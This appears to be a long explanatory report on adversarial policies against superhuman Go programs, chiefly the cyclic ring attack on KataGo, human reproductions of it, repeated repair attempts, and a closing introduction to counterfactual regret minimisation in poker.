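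But KataGo never seems to have misevaluated its position in the two games it lost. It started both far behind, its estimates reflected that throughout, and it gained ground on Shin in each. Nothing in its games against Shin resembles the exploit in one game published with *Adversarial policies in Go*, where an adversary program lures KataGo into a disaster it could easily have avoided, perhaps even with moves that a player with a few months' experience would find.

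His methods were also good play in general. Simplifying when ahead is standard advice in any handicap game, and professionals use the same long joseki against each other. KataGo lacked a way to counter this approach by making the game messier, but that is a fairly mild limitation. The two wins therefore mostly reflect ordinary playing strength, helped by the preparation a professional would do for any important opponent.

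Shin's rank probably helped him. Morse says that FineArt, another strong program, wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals who take two stones, and slightly less against the very best. A player with a 10% chance in each game would win at least two out of three only about 3% of the time. However, Shin had a different opponent and much more time to think than players get in those games. Larger handicaps allow a more direct comparison. Shin said before the match that he had never lost to a program of this kind with three stones, while the Korea Herald reports that some professionals lost to KataGo with four. Neither account gives the number of games or the settings, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

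Shin gave conflicting accounts of his practice, so it is harder to tell how much he improved through it. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *알파고 이후 10년…‘인류 최강’ 신진서, AI와 ‘반상의 대결’*, he said three days before the match that he had never won with two stones before the organisers approached him, but had won more often once he began preparing seriously. A week after the last game, he told Seoul Shinmun that he had not won with two stones in preparation either, even against weaker versions. If the earlier account is right, he was learning to play this opponent, much as the StarCraft II professionals did over their 20 games against ROA-Star. But his first two-stone wins came in the match itself if the later account is right, which makes luck a more plausible explanation for them.

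After winning the series, Shin said he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones, according to The Korea Times.

A rematch could show how much of his result came from his own strength and how much from KataGo's cautious play. KataGo has a handicap mode that makes it play more aggressively against a weaker opponent, trained on games in which one side searches more than the other. Morse believes the organisers had turned this mode down for the match, although the strange opening move in the first game had made him think it was on. He has heard that the sponsors want to hold a match every year, and that for the next one they may switch the mode on fully and let KataGo calculate during its opponent's turns.

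## The cyclic attack on KataGo and the amateur who learned it

Researchers trained adversaries against frozen agents on simulated robots before they tried it on Go. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained new opponents to beat agents that had learned sumo wrestling, penalty kicks and a blocking game by self-play. As goalkeeper or blocker, the adversary never stood up. In the blocking game it lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner failed to get past it 86% of the time, against 47% for an ordinary blocker. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner beat the same adversary in 99% of games, so its earlier losses came from seeing the adversary. A blocker that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1% of the time, so odd behaviour alone was not enough. The adversaries needed under 3% of the training steps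 that their victims had used.

Those victims were not especially good at their sports, and a much stronger agent might not have had the same weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues chose KataGo for the next test because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). They posted their first results in November 2022.

### Training the adversary

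KataGo is free to download, so the researchers could run a frozen copy. They let the adversary look up the copy's move probabilities and winning chances in any position, but not the numbers inside its network. Otherwise the adversary could only place stones and pass, like any player.

Like KataGo, the adversary combines a neural network with search. Its network is much smaller and needs about a fiftieth of the computation per position. The network started from random weights, which steered training toward finding weaknesses instead of producing another strong Go player. The adversary trained by playing against the frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves.

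The adversary had to search differently from an ordinary Go program, which models its opponent as choosing moves the way it does. On its own turns the adversary's search uses the usual rule, but on KataGo's turns it draws the reply from KataGo's network. This models KataGo exactly when KataGo plays straight from its network, but underestimates its strength when KataGo also searches.

Go programmers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions a program evaluates before each move. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs KataGo's full search for every imagined reply. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for KataGo, each move takes 600 × 4,096, or about 2.5 million, evaluations. The version that needs less computation worked well enough for nearly all of their results.

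A random player loses every game to KataGo and learns little from losing, much as AlphaStar's new exploiters did. KataGo's developers publish the network from every stage of its training, so the adversary played first against an early, weak one and moved to a later one whenever it won more than half its games. After it reached the strongest network, the researchers let KataGo search, and raised the amount in steps from 2 visits to 131,072. The adversary had to win 75% of its games at each of these steps before moving on.

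Training the final adversary took about 2,223 days on one standard graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training took at least 15,881 such days, so the adversary needed at most 14% as much computing. It played proportionally even fewer training games, about 1 million to KataGo's 57 million, because each of its late games against a deeply searching KataGo took a lot of computing. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing, won 94% of its games against KataGo set to 4,096 visits.

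### The passing attack

The researchers' first adversary needed far less training, 0.13% as much as KataGo, and many Go players considered its wins a technicality. It took one corner of the board and scattered hopeless stones over the rest. KataGo, apparently winning by a huge margin, passed. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and the adversary won under the scoring rules.

At the end of a game, human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The rules KataGo was using, a slightly modified form of the Tromp-Taylor rules for computer Go, have no such step. An area counts for a player only if the opponent has no stones left in it, apart from some that the program can prove are dead. KataGo's territory was full of stray enemy stones that it had not captured, so most of that territory scored nothing. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo predicted after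 its last move that it would win by about 135 points on average, when one more pass would end the game with KataGo losing by 86.

Posters in the Online Go Server forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* objected that these games stopped after about 150 moves, before anyone could count the territory properly. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo trained under these rules at least as often as under any others, that its network receives the rules as an input, and that they had turned off its optional features for playing like a person. This is a good answer to the charge of unfairness, because KataGo made a real mistake under the rules it had been given, though the mistake would not have affected the result of a game against a person under ordinary human scoring.

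A better objection is that the attack beat only a weakened KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, which plays at roughly the level of a top-100 European player, but only 15% when KataGo searched with 8 visits a move. FAR AI, a research organisation where several of the authors work, concedes in *Pass attack* that a small amount of search stops the attack.

Even very crude play worked against KataGo when KataGo played without search. A script that played random moves as close to the edge as possible won 45% of its games as White. An older KataGo network lost every game to a script that played completely at random. These scripts did badly when KataGo used four or more search visits a move.

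The researchers then changed KataGo so that it could not pass while the game was still open. The first adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against this version. They then trained a second adversary from scratch against the changed KataGo, and this adversary found the cyclic attack.

### How the ring dies

In the cyclic attack, KataGo's stones form a connected ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, while more of the adversary's stones surround the ring and cut it off from the rest of the board. KataGo can save the ring by breaking out, capturing some of the stones around or inside it, or making two eyes. If it does none of these, the adversary fills the ring's liberties one at a time and captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

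In a typical game that Wang and colleagues analyse, the adversary plays White against KataGo with 1,600 visits. The adversary opens poorly, and KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary starts a small group in one quarter of the board. This group would normally be considered dead. Elsewhere the adversary mostly plays near the edges and lets KataGo take the centre. The researchers suspect this is a kind of deliberate preparation, because it makes KataGo so strong in the centre that KataGo treats later moves there as safe to ignore.

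At move 74 the adversary begins to use its "dead" stones. Over the next hundred moves or so it surrounds KataGo's stones in the upper left, which by now form a ring. The encirclement is slow and easy to see, and KataGo could rescue the ring with a simple move at any time until move 189, but it plays elsewhere. After move 189 the ring can't escape, and KataGo never recovers in the remaining 109 moves.

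In games like this, KataGo usually predicts a win with more than 99% confidence until very late, often until one move before the capture. The adversary's estimate changes much more gradually.

The adversary took a long time to learn this. About 40% of the way through training, it was winning by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, most of which were not rings. That worked well against KataGo without search but almost never against KataGo with 4,096 visits. Later, most of the groups it captured were rings, and it began to beat a searching KataGo only once it could make the ring impossible to save several moves before the capture. In all ten lost games that the researchers examined, it had built a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four of them, it missed a chance to capture the ring immediately or on its next turn with correct play.

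### Why KataGo misjudges rings

David Wu, KataGo's creator, thinks the network counts a ring's liberties more than once, as he explains in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explainer of the attack. Each layer of a network like KataGo's combines information only from neighbouring points, so information crosses the board one step at a time. The network can count the liberties of a long chain of stones by keeping a running total in each direction. If three liberties lie to the east of a stone and the stone touches one more, the total passed west becomes four.

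This works for any group that branches without closing up. In a closed loop, however, the total can come back around and include the same liberties two or three times, so a ring with five liberties might look as safe as a group with fifteen. A correct method would have to track where each liberty came from, which is harder to learn, and self-play did little to train the network to do this. Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. In professional play, they are so rare that they tend to make the news.

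The best evidence for this comes from small edits to a position. Wang and colleagues changed the colour of a single stone so that the ring was no longer closed. Every group kept its liberties and its fate, and the best move stayed the same, but many KataGo networks evaluated the position very differently. Wu made similar edits and found that the error occurred only if the surrounding stones linked back to themselves, so surrounding a group was not enough to cause it.

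The researchers also compared the network's internal signals for two positions that differ by one stone, only one of which contains a ring. The signals were fairly similar up to the 25th layer, but at the 26th, a few channels differed sharply across the whole board. The same channels changed when KataGo later trained on ring positions. These results show where the ring affects the network, though the cause may lie in an earlier layer.

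The explainer's writer doubted that this was a complete explanation, because KataGo can solve simpler problems with liberties inside a group. Wu answered that those positions support his account because they have no large ring. He was more than 70% confident in its general outline. A later result makes the part about neighbouring points less convincing. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a Go program built on a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly, is also vulnerable. The rarity of rings in training may matter more than how the network passes information.

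### More search and other programs

Wang and colleagues tested the finished adversary, with 600 visits a move, against several opponents:

| Opponent | Opponent's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, early passing blocked | none beyond the network | 1,048 | 100% |
| KataGo, early passing blocked | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| KataGo | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
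| KataGo | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |
| Leela Zero | up to 40,000 | 132 | 6.1% |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 | 142 | 3.5% |

The third row shows that the adversary, which had trained against a version of KataGo with altered passing, did just as well against the normal version. This answers a possible complaint about the alteration.

KataGo with 4,096 visits is far stronger than any person. Wang and colleagues estimate that it overtakes the best humans at around 128 visits. They add up rating gaps between several programs and human professionals, which assumes that the gaps hold across different opponents. Their own attack violates that assumption. Still, the gaps come from ordinary games, in which ratings generally predict results well, and one of the programs had beaten four top-30 professionals 20–0.

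Search does help. The fall from 97% to 82% is too large to be chance, though 50 games are too few to separate 82% from 72%. In another test, the researchers took ten positions where KataGo, searching with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to save the game, and with 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight of them. But the traps were deeper in the games it lost with 10 million visits. The decisive mistake came about eight moves before the capture, compared with six when an earlier adversary played against a shallower search.

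Ten million visits take more than an hour a move on a good home computer, so searching that long is not a practical defence. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it chose a losing move in all five. The search relies on the network's evaluations, so if the network evaluates a ring wrongly and with high confidence, even a very long search can go wrong.

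The adversary never trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, which are separate programs from KataGo, and during these games it predicted their replies with KataGo's network. It won only a few per cent of the games, but the best people almost never beat these programs. Tony Wang, in a comment on the explainer, points out that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top human would have a rating in the world's top 250.

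The low numbers may also understate how many programs share the weakness. In RobertJasiek's *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a thread on another Go forum, Wu writes that he had tested Leela Zero, ELF and probably MiniGo on ring positions, and that all made the same error. Programs play differently, so an attack tuned to KataGo's moves may fail to produce a ring against another program, even one that would misjudge the ring if it appeared.

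A very early, much weaker KataGo network resisted the attack better than the strong one, but the attack worked against a network from about a quarter of the way through training. Researchers who studied an earlier form of the attack concluded that the weak network was no better at detecting the danger. Like a human beginner, it made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, and some of them happened to save the group. Stronger networks skip these moves because they are usually wasted.

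### The novice who beat the adversary

Tony Wang, the paper's first author, is a novice at Go. According to FAR AI's *Human games*, he played the cyclic adversary twice and won by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. He beat the earlier passing adversary by more than 250 points in each of two games.

His wins complete a loop in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best professionals, professionals beat novices, and this novice beat the adversary. Under the Elo formula, a player who wins 97.3% of games is about 620 points stronger than the opponent. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with only 512 visits is already some 650 points above the top human player, so the formula would put the adversary well over 1,200 points above that player.

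The researchers also let the public play the adversary for a month on KGS, an online Go server. The adversary played more than 2,300 games and finished with a rank of around 17 kyu. Amateur ranks count down from about 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan to about 7 dan, so a 17 kyu player knows little beyond the rules. Some of the games were against other programs, so the rank doesn't purely measure how the adversary does against people.

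These games were slightly unfair to the adversary, because it chose its moves as if people would reply the way KataGo does. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much, since the attack worked poorly even against some other versions of KataGo. People generally don't let a surrounded ring of stones be captured, and the adversary has few other ways to win.

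The adversary is a real counterpart to Eli, the weak player with an exploit in the invented example. It also goes against the expectation, based on the spinning-top model, that play near the top has almost no cycles. That expectation may still hold for sound strategies. KataGo plays close to the top level against those, but far worse against one unsound strategy that exploits its particular error.

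### Kellin Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine, another of the paper's authors, is a strong amateur. FAR AI's *Game analysis* gives his rank as 6 dan. This agrees with a Financial Times article, quoted by the American Go Association, that places him one level below the top amateur rank. The explainer compares this to an international master in chess. Pelrine worked out the method by studying the adversary's games, then used it without a computer's help during play.

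In February 2023, the press reported that he had beaten KataGo in 14 games out of 15, as in Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. The score is right, but the opponent was a particular bot, JBXKata005, which somebody outside the research team was running on KGS with a customised KataGo. It ranked 9 dan there and was the strongest bot available at the time. FAR AI and the paper list several other results as well:

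| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005 | Even games | 14 wins, 1 loss |
| JBXKata005 | Bot received 3, 5 or 9 handicap stones | Won with each handicap |
| KataGo, tournament network | 100,000 visits per move | Won |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits per move | Won |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits per move | 6 wins, 3 losses |

The win at 100,000 visits addresses the question of whether the KGS bot was running at full strength, because KataGo at that setting is well beyond any professional in normal play. It is only one published game, so it shows that the attack can work at that setting but is little evidence of how often it does.

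Fourteen wins in 15 games are compatible with a true win rate from about 68% to nearly 100%. Pelrine did less well against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, perhaps because he had learned the attack from games against KataGo. But they played only nine games, so the difference could easily be luck.

The game with nine handicap stones is the most striking. Wang and colleagues say that a professional who received nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or program. Shin Jin-seo took only two in his match. (He faced a KataGo that had trained on ring positions, though *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new adversaries could still beat such retrained versions.)

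Pelrine's win over KataGo at 100,000 visits shows the method. By move 36 he had placed the inside group in the upper right. By move 95 he had arranged the stones so that KataGo's best move was to close the ring. By move 122 he had surrounded the ring. KataGo then had many chances to react, but by move 210 none of its stones in that area could avoid capture, and it resigned.

He also had to keep enough territory elsewhere for the capture to win the game. In his one loss to JBXKata005, he captured the ring as planned, but the bot had enough points on the rest of the board to win.

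### Who found it, and who can use it

A program discovered how to win with the attack, though people had already noticed part of the weakness. Wu recalls that he and others learned of it in 2020 or 2021, from positions with rings that KataGo evaluated wrongly. Nobody seems to have known that a player could produce such positions at will. Professionals and amateurs had practiced with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited the weakness in that time. They had not heard of it themselves until their adversary started making rings.

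One commenter on the explainer thought it misleading to credit humans with beating KataGo when the strategy had taken a large amount of computing to find. The writer replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and nobody credits the computers with their wins. Pelrine certainly deserves credit for his score, but his games are evidence about how hard the attack is to carry out. The three years in which nobody used it are better evidence about how hard it is to find. High rank apparently didn't help much with finding it. Strong players practise against KataGo by playing well, so they have no reason to build a doomed group and wait for the program to surround it.

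Carrying out the attack seems to need some skill, but far less than a professional has. Pelrine, as quoted by Mezha.Media, called the method "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn. The explainer suggests that most readers could not do it, but that players with sound basic skills could. The attacker needs to keep the inside group useful, hold the encirclement together and judge when the capture is valuable enough.

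The lowest rank linked to a success is 5 kyu. According to a poster in RobertJasiek's thread, a 5-kyu player on the Online Go Server reported exploiting the weakness about two months before Pelrine's result became news. One amateur rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, so this player would be about ten stones weaker than Pelrine. The thread doesn't include the search settings, handicap or number of attempts, and a single self-reported success can't establish a win rate.

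Wang and colleagues report that other people have repeated the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, but they don't give the players' ranks. Tony Wang also mentions a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili who appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo after giving them a nine-stone handicap. These reports make it unlikely that the attack depended on a special talent of Pelrine's. To find out how much rank matters, someone would have to teach the method to players from, say, 10 kyu to 6 dan and have each play the same frozen KataGo a few dozen times. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

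There also seems to be no published record of a professional winning with the attack. Professionals could presumably learn it faster than Pelrine did, but they have had few public chances to use it because formal matches against Go programs are now rare. Shin played one three years after the method became widely known, but he chose a different plan.

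## Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began trying to train away the exploit in mid-December 2022, about two months before the press reported Kellin Pelrine's wins over a KataGo bot. Wang and colleagues had given Wu records of their adversary's games, and he used them to add ring positions to KataGo's training.

### Adding rings to the training games

About 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games now started from positions where the cyclic attack was already under way. Wu spent several hours adding contrasting examples by hand, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties, so that the network would have to distinguish safe rings from ones that would be captured. Go players online later found other kinds of ring, and the share of games starting from cyclic positions rose to a few tenths of a percent. In early 2023, Wu wrote in the comments on *There are (probably)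 no superhuman Go AIs* that the network's evaluations of many ring positions had already changed dramatically, though some kinds seemed harder to learn than others.

The change worked well against the original adversary, which had won 97.3% of its games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits a move. Against the May 2023 network, the adversary won 5.9% of 2,000 games when KataGo played without search and none of 400 when KataGo searched.

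Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks. This took 1,155 GPU-days (days on one standard graphics processor), about half as many as its original training. It then won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing rings, though in a sample game the ring was in the middle of one side instead of in the corner. The adversary had also become more specialised, and its win rate against the unrepaired network fell from 97% to 56%.

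Wang and colleagues guessed from the training curve that a 90% win rate would take about 10,000 GPU-days, several times what the original adversary had needed. The repair seemed at least to have greatly increased the compute needed to beat KataGo.

### New attacks on the repaired KataGo

That guess was probably too high. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked two later networks, from December 2023 and May 2024. Since the repair began, these had processed 3.3 and 4.7 times as many training positions as the May 2023 network. The original adversary no longer won any games against the repaired KataGo, but new adversaries did.

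The researchers trained a "continuous" adversary, so called because it trained against a series of new KataGo releases. It won 65% of its games against the December network at 4,096 visits. It nearly always built the same shape inside the ring. The researchers suspect the repair blocked many forms of the attack and left only narrow ones.

Another new adversary, called "gift", exploits a weakness unrelated to rings. Most Go rules include a superko rule, which forbids moves that recreate an earlier whole-board position. The adversary sets up a situation where KataGo needlessly offers two stones. The adversary captures them, and KataGo would normally take one stone back, but superko forbids it. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by superko, and the gift would have gained KataGo nothing even without the rule.

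Wu added positions from both adversaries to KataGo's training in February 2024. Against the May 2024 network, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for another 293 GPU-days. They call the result the "big" adversary because it builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 75% of its games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

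### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's repair had used hand-picked positions in a tiny share of games, so the researchers also tried devoting a much larger share to the repair. They started from the unrepaired 2022 network and trained it with 18% of its games against the frozen original adversary and the rest against itself. They then trained the adversary to beat the repaired network, trained the network against the new adversary, and so on for nine rounds. AlphaStar's league also trained its agents against exploiters, though it used many at once.

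Each repaired network learned to beat the latest adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it still beat all the earlier ones. But it rarely won 100% of games, even against an opponent that plays terrible Go. The nine repairs took 282 GPU-days in total, while the attacks took 5,114.

The ninth adversary, which no network had trained against, won 59% of its games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The researchers also trained two adversaries against the final network without giving them access to the networks from earlier rounds. The "atari" adversary leaves many stones in atari, meaning open to immediate capture, and the "stall" adversary begins by passing several times. Both found ring attacks that worked well at 512 visits, where KataGo is already stronger than any human, but almost never at 4,096. The atari adversary passed a 60% win rate at 256 visits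 after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary did against the unrepaired network.

The heavier repair also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final repaired one when both used 4,096 visits.

Some rounds made the repair look more successful than it was. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did badly when their targets used 16 or more visits. ROA-Star's developers similarly found that exploiters in their AlphaStar copy stopped winning. But the ninth KataGo adversary beat the networks from all nine rounds. The three earlier adversaries had probably got stuck during training, so their losses were poor evidence that their targets were safe.

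### A different kind of network

KataGo's network was convolutional at the time, meaning it passed information only between neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that this caused its trouble with rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which doesn't have that restriction. Training took 563 GPU-days, far less than KataGo's. They estimate that at 65,536 visits the program plays slightly above the level of the best humans.

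Few professionals are known to have played this program, but three games against them roughly support this estimate. The program beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, and split two games with Ryan Li, a 4-dan. Li won the first by steering it into a known weak spot, the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult corner sequence that early versions of KataGo had also played badly. He still had to play accurately for the rest of that game. He agreed not to use the sequence in the second game and lost.

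The original adversary, which had never played the new transformer program, won 2.5% of its games at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits, again using rings. The retrained adversary also did very well against a small convolutional network trained in a similar way, so the flaw it exploited wasn't specific to transformers.

The new program even misevaluated a ring on an 11-by-11 board. At 512 visits, its estimate of White's winning chance averaged 80% in a position that Black was winning. After the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 2%. Convolutional networks may still make rings harder to learn, but they can't be the whole cause.

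The results for all the repaired or rebuilt programs are below. An adversary's compute includes the training of any earlier adversary it started from.

| Program | New adversary | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained original | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
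| KataGo, December 2023 | Continuous | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Continuous | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Big | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Big | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Atari | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
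| After nine rounds | Stall | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Stall | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained original | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is so high because the transformer program had very little training. The extra training that adapted the adversary to it took 73% as much compute as training the program itself. Every adversary in the table except the gift adversary wins by capturing a ring.

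### What a person could still do

Pelrine, who had beaten a KataGo bot 14–1 with the original attack, studied the new adversaries' games and tried to copy four of them without computer help.

| Attack | Program | Visits per move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | 1 | Won |
| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | 256 and 512 | Several attempts, all failed |
| Continuous | KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Won after more than 20 attempts |
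| Big | KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Won on the third attempt |
| Ring attack | Vision transformer | 65,536 | Won; the easiest of the four |

The gift attack works only if KataGo searches the corner enough to favor the gift, but not enough to find what happens two moves later. The adversary program can apparently manage this at 512 visits, but Pelrine could not. Ring attacks require less precision, because KataGo's fatal mistake can come so many moves before the capture that a modest search won't find it in time.

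The continuous attack took so many attempts because it requires a chain of several exact shapes. In the game Pelrine won, his last threat against the ring was also a natural move for another purpose, which may have drawn KataGo's search away from the danger. KataGo chose the same losing reply when the researchers gave it 4,096 visits. The big attack was much simpler to copy because Pelrine mainly had to make the inside group large without letting KataGo invade it.

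The repair therefore made at least some forms of the attack harder for a person, but not impossible. These are single successes by a 6-dan amateur who knew the method unusually well, so they don't give a win rate. Nobody seems to have published comparable attempts by weaker players or professionals, so it is unclear whether the repair raised the rank an attacker needs. Pelrine also relied on the adversaries to find the new versions of the attack.

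### Why the repairs fail

One explanation is that rings come in too many kinds. A ring can be large or small, with or without an eye, and the group inside it can be dead, alive or undecided. The ring and the group inside may be racing to capture each other, and there may be more fighting outside. Each combination can need a different answer. Ordinary self-play provides good coverage of the equivalent fights without rings but rarely produces large rings, and a set of added positions covers only some of the cases. On this view, a large enough set would work.

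The small amount of computing each repair needed supports this, as does the way the adversaries changed over the nine rounds. The inside group grew, shrank and moved across the board as the network learned to handle the previous version. Attacks also seem to become narrower or take more computing, as the continuous adversary's single repeated shape suggests. Tseng and colleagues think that faster ways of finding attacks could help, since the attacks used about 18 times as much computing as the defences. A poster in *Ars Technica article about go*, a forum thread, suggested getting more rings with less computing by also training KataGo on toroidal Go, a variant in which opposite edges of the board join up and rings are more common.

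The competing explanation is that the network learns only particular examples of rings, not the general concept. A person who can defend against one of these ring attacks can almost certainly defend against them all, by capturing the small group inside before the ring runs out of liberties. The networks trained on many games in which rings decided the result and still lost to slightly different rings.

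This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an adversary searches for whatever its target gets wrong. If a network judged 99% of ring types correctly, a successful adversary would still use the other 1%, and its win rate would be little evidence of how well the network judges the rest.

Tests against adversaries that trained on a different target avoid this problem, and their results are mixed. The ninth adversary won 36% of its games against the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits, despite never having trained against it. That is a high rate for an attack not tailored to its target, so Wu's ring positions had left KataGo with a fairly broad weakness. By contrast, the continuous adversary won only 5% of its games against the network from the ninth round. The networks got better at resisting the continuous adversary over the first four rounds, although they never trained against it, and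 then stopped improving. They apparently learned something general about rings, but not enough to defend against every attack.

A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had predicted a worse outcome, arguing that a network that can't represent rings in general might learn to guard against them in one corner, lose to them in another, and forget the first lesson while learning the second. The networks showed no such forgetting over the nine rounds, since each still beat all the earlier adversaries. But this may be because the researchers kept games from every earlier round in the training data.

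These explanations are compatible, because a shortage of examples leaves a network with a poor general concept, and such a network needs more examples. The results don't clearly favour either explanation. To tell them apart, researchers could leave a whole family of rings out of training and then measure how often the network misjudges randomly chosen members of that family.

Other weaknesses of Go programs have been easier to fix. Wang and colleagues describe how KataGo's developers dealt with ladders, long zigzag chases that beginners learn early, by adding a hand-written routine that works out the result and passes it to the network. The developers fixed the Flying Dagger, a family of corner sequences, by adding many of its variations to the training. Fights over rings are harder to fix because they don't follow a simple rule, as ladders do, or belong to one family of sequences, as the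 Flying Dagger does.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability, because it gives an agent little reason to explore unusual positions. They suggest training against a wider population of opponents, or letting the defender keep learning while the attacker looks for an exploit. The second idea would change the problem considerably, since the attacker would no longer face an agent that has stopped learning.

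### KataGo since 2024

No one seems to have published a test of the cyclic attack on any KataGo network released after May 2024, or a new attack or repair in 2025 or 2026. KataGo has changed a good deal since May 2024. Its public update log records a much larger network in April 2026 and the first official release to support transformers on 29 July. The project began switching its self-play games to transformers in late August. In mid-September its developers reported that training was going well, though they thought training problems were keeping the new networks weaker than they should be. The log contains no mention of rings or the cyclic attack.

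Transformers alone probably won't remove the weakness, given the result with the vision transformer. Tseng and colleagues also cite a 2024 test of ResTNet, a hybrid of convolutional and transformer layers, which handled a fixed set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable. But neither program had KataGo's years of training on added ring positions, so the new KataGo could do better than both.

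Nobody appears to have tested the exploit on the version that Shin Jin-seo faced either. His match ended on 21 July, eight days before the first official release with transformers, so he probably played a convolutional network. Since new adversaries beat both the 2023 and 2024 networks, his opponent may well have had the same weakness. But with 20 seconds a move on four graphics cards, KataGo probably searched far more than the 4,096 visits at which Pelrine beat the December 2023 network. It is unknown whether any person could make the attack work under those conditions.

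## Poker and Stratego agents trained towards equilibrium

KataGo's developers trained it to win and repaired its weaknesses as people found them. The developers of the strongest poker and Stratego programs aimed from the start for a strategy close to equilibrium. Even an opponent who knows an equilibrium strategy exactly can't beat it on average. In poker, researchers can partly check how close a program comes to equilibrium.

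Most of this work concerns two-player Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear face up over four rounds of betting. Players can match the other player's bet, raise it, or fold, which gives up the pot. If neither folds, the best five-card hand wins. Before each hand, one player must put in a fixed amount called the big blind, and the other puts in half as much. They swap these roles after every hand.

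Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mBB/h). A player who folds every hand loses one big blind in one role and half a big blind in the other, which averages 750 mBB/h.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

The standard way to train a poker agent is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2008). The program plays both sides of the game and keeps a table with an entry for every decision a player can face. It starts by choosing at random, then repeats four steps:

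1. At each decision, it works out what each action would earn on average if both sides otherwise kept their current strategies.
2. It subtracts what the current strategy earns there. The difference is the action's regret. The program weights it by how likely the cards and the opponent's choices are to lead to that decision, assuming that the player was trying to get there (hence "counterfactual").
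3. It adds the regret to a running total for that action.
4. In the next round, it plays each action in proportion to its total, and ignores actions with negative totals.

If $R_t(a)$ is the total for action $a$ after $t$ rounds, the probability of playing $a$ in the next round is

$$\sigma_{t+1}(a) = \frac{\max(R_t(a), 0)}{\sum_b \max(R_t(b), 0)}$$

Suppose that at one decision folding earns 0 chips, calling earns 30 and raising earns 60. A random choice earns 30 on average, so the regrets are −30, 0 and +30, and the program always raises in the next round. The other side then learns to punish raises, and raising now earns −10. Compared with that, folding would have been 10 chips better and calling 40 better. The totals become −20, 40 and 30, so the program next calls 57% of the time and raises 43%. (The example leaves out the weighting.)

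The strategy can keep swinging like this from round to round, but its average over all the rounds settles. If each side's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$ per round and both play their average strategies, neither could gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by switching.

Many CFR agents use no neural network. They look up their strategy in a huge table or recompute part of it by search during a hand. They still count as learned agents because the strategy comes from self-play.

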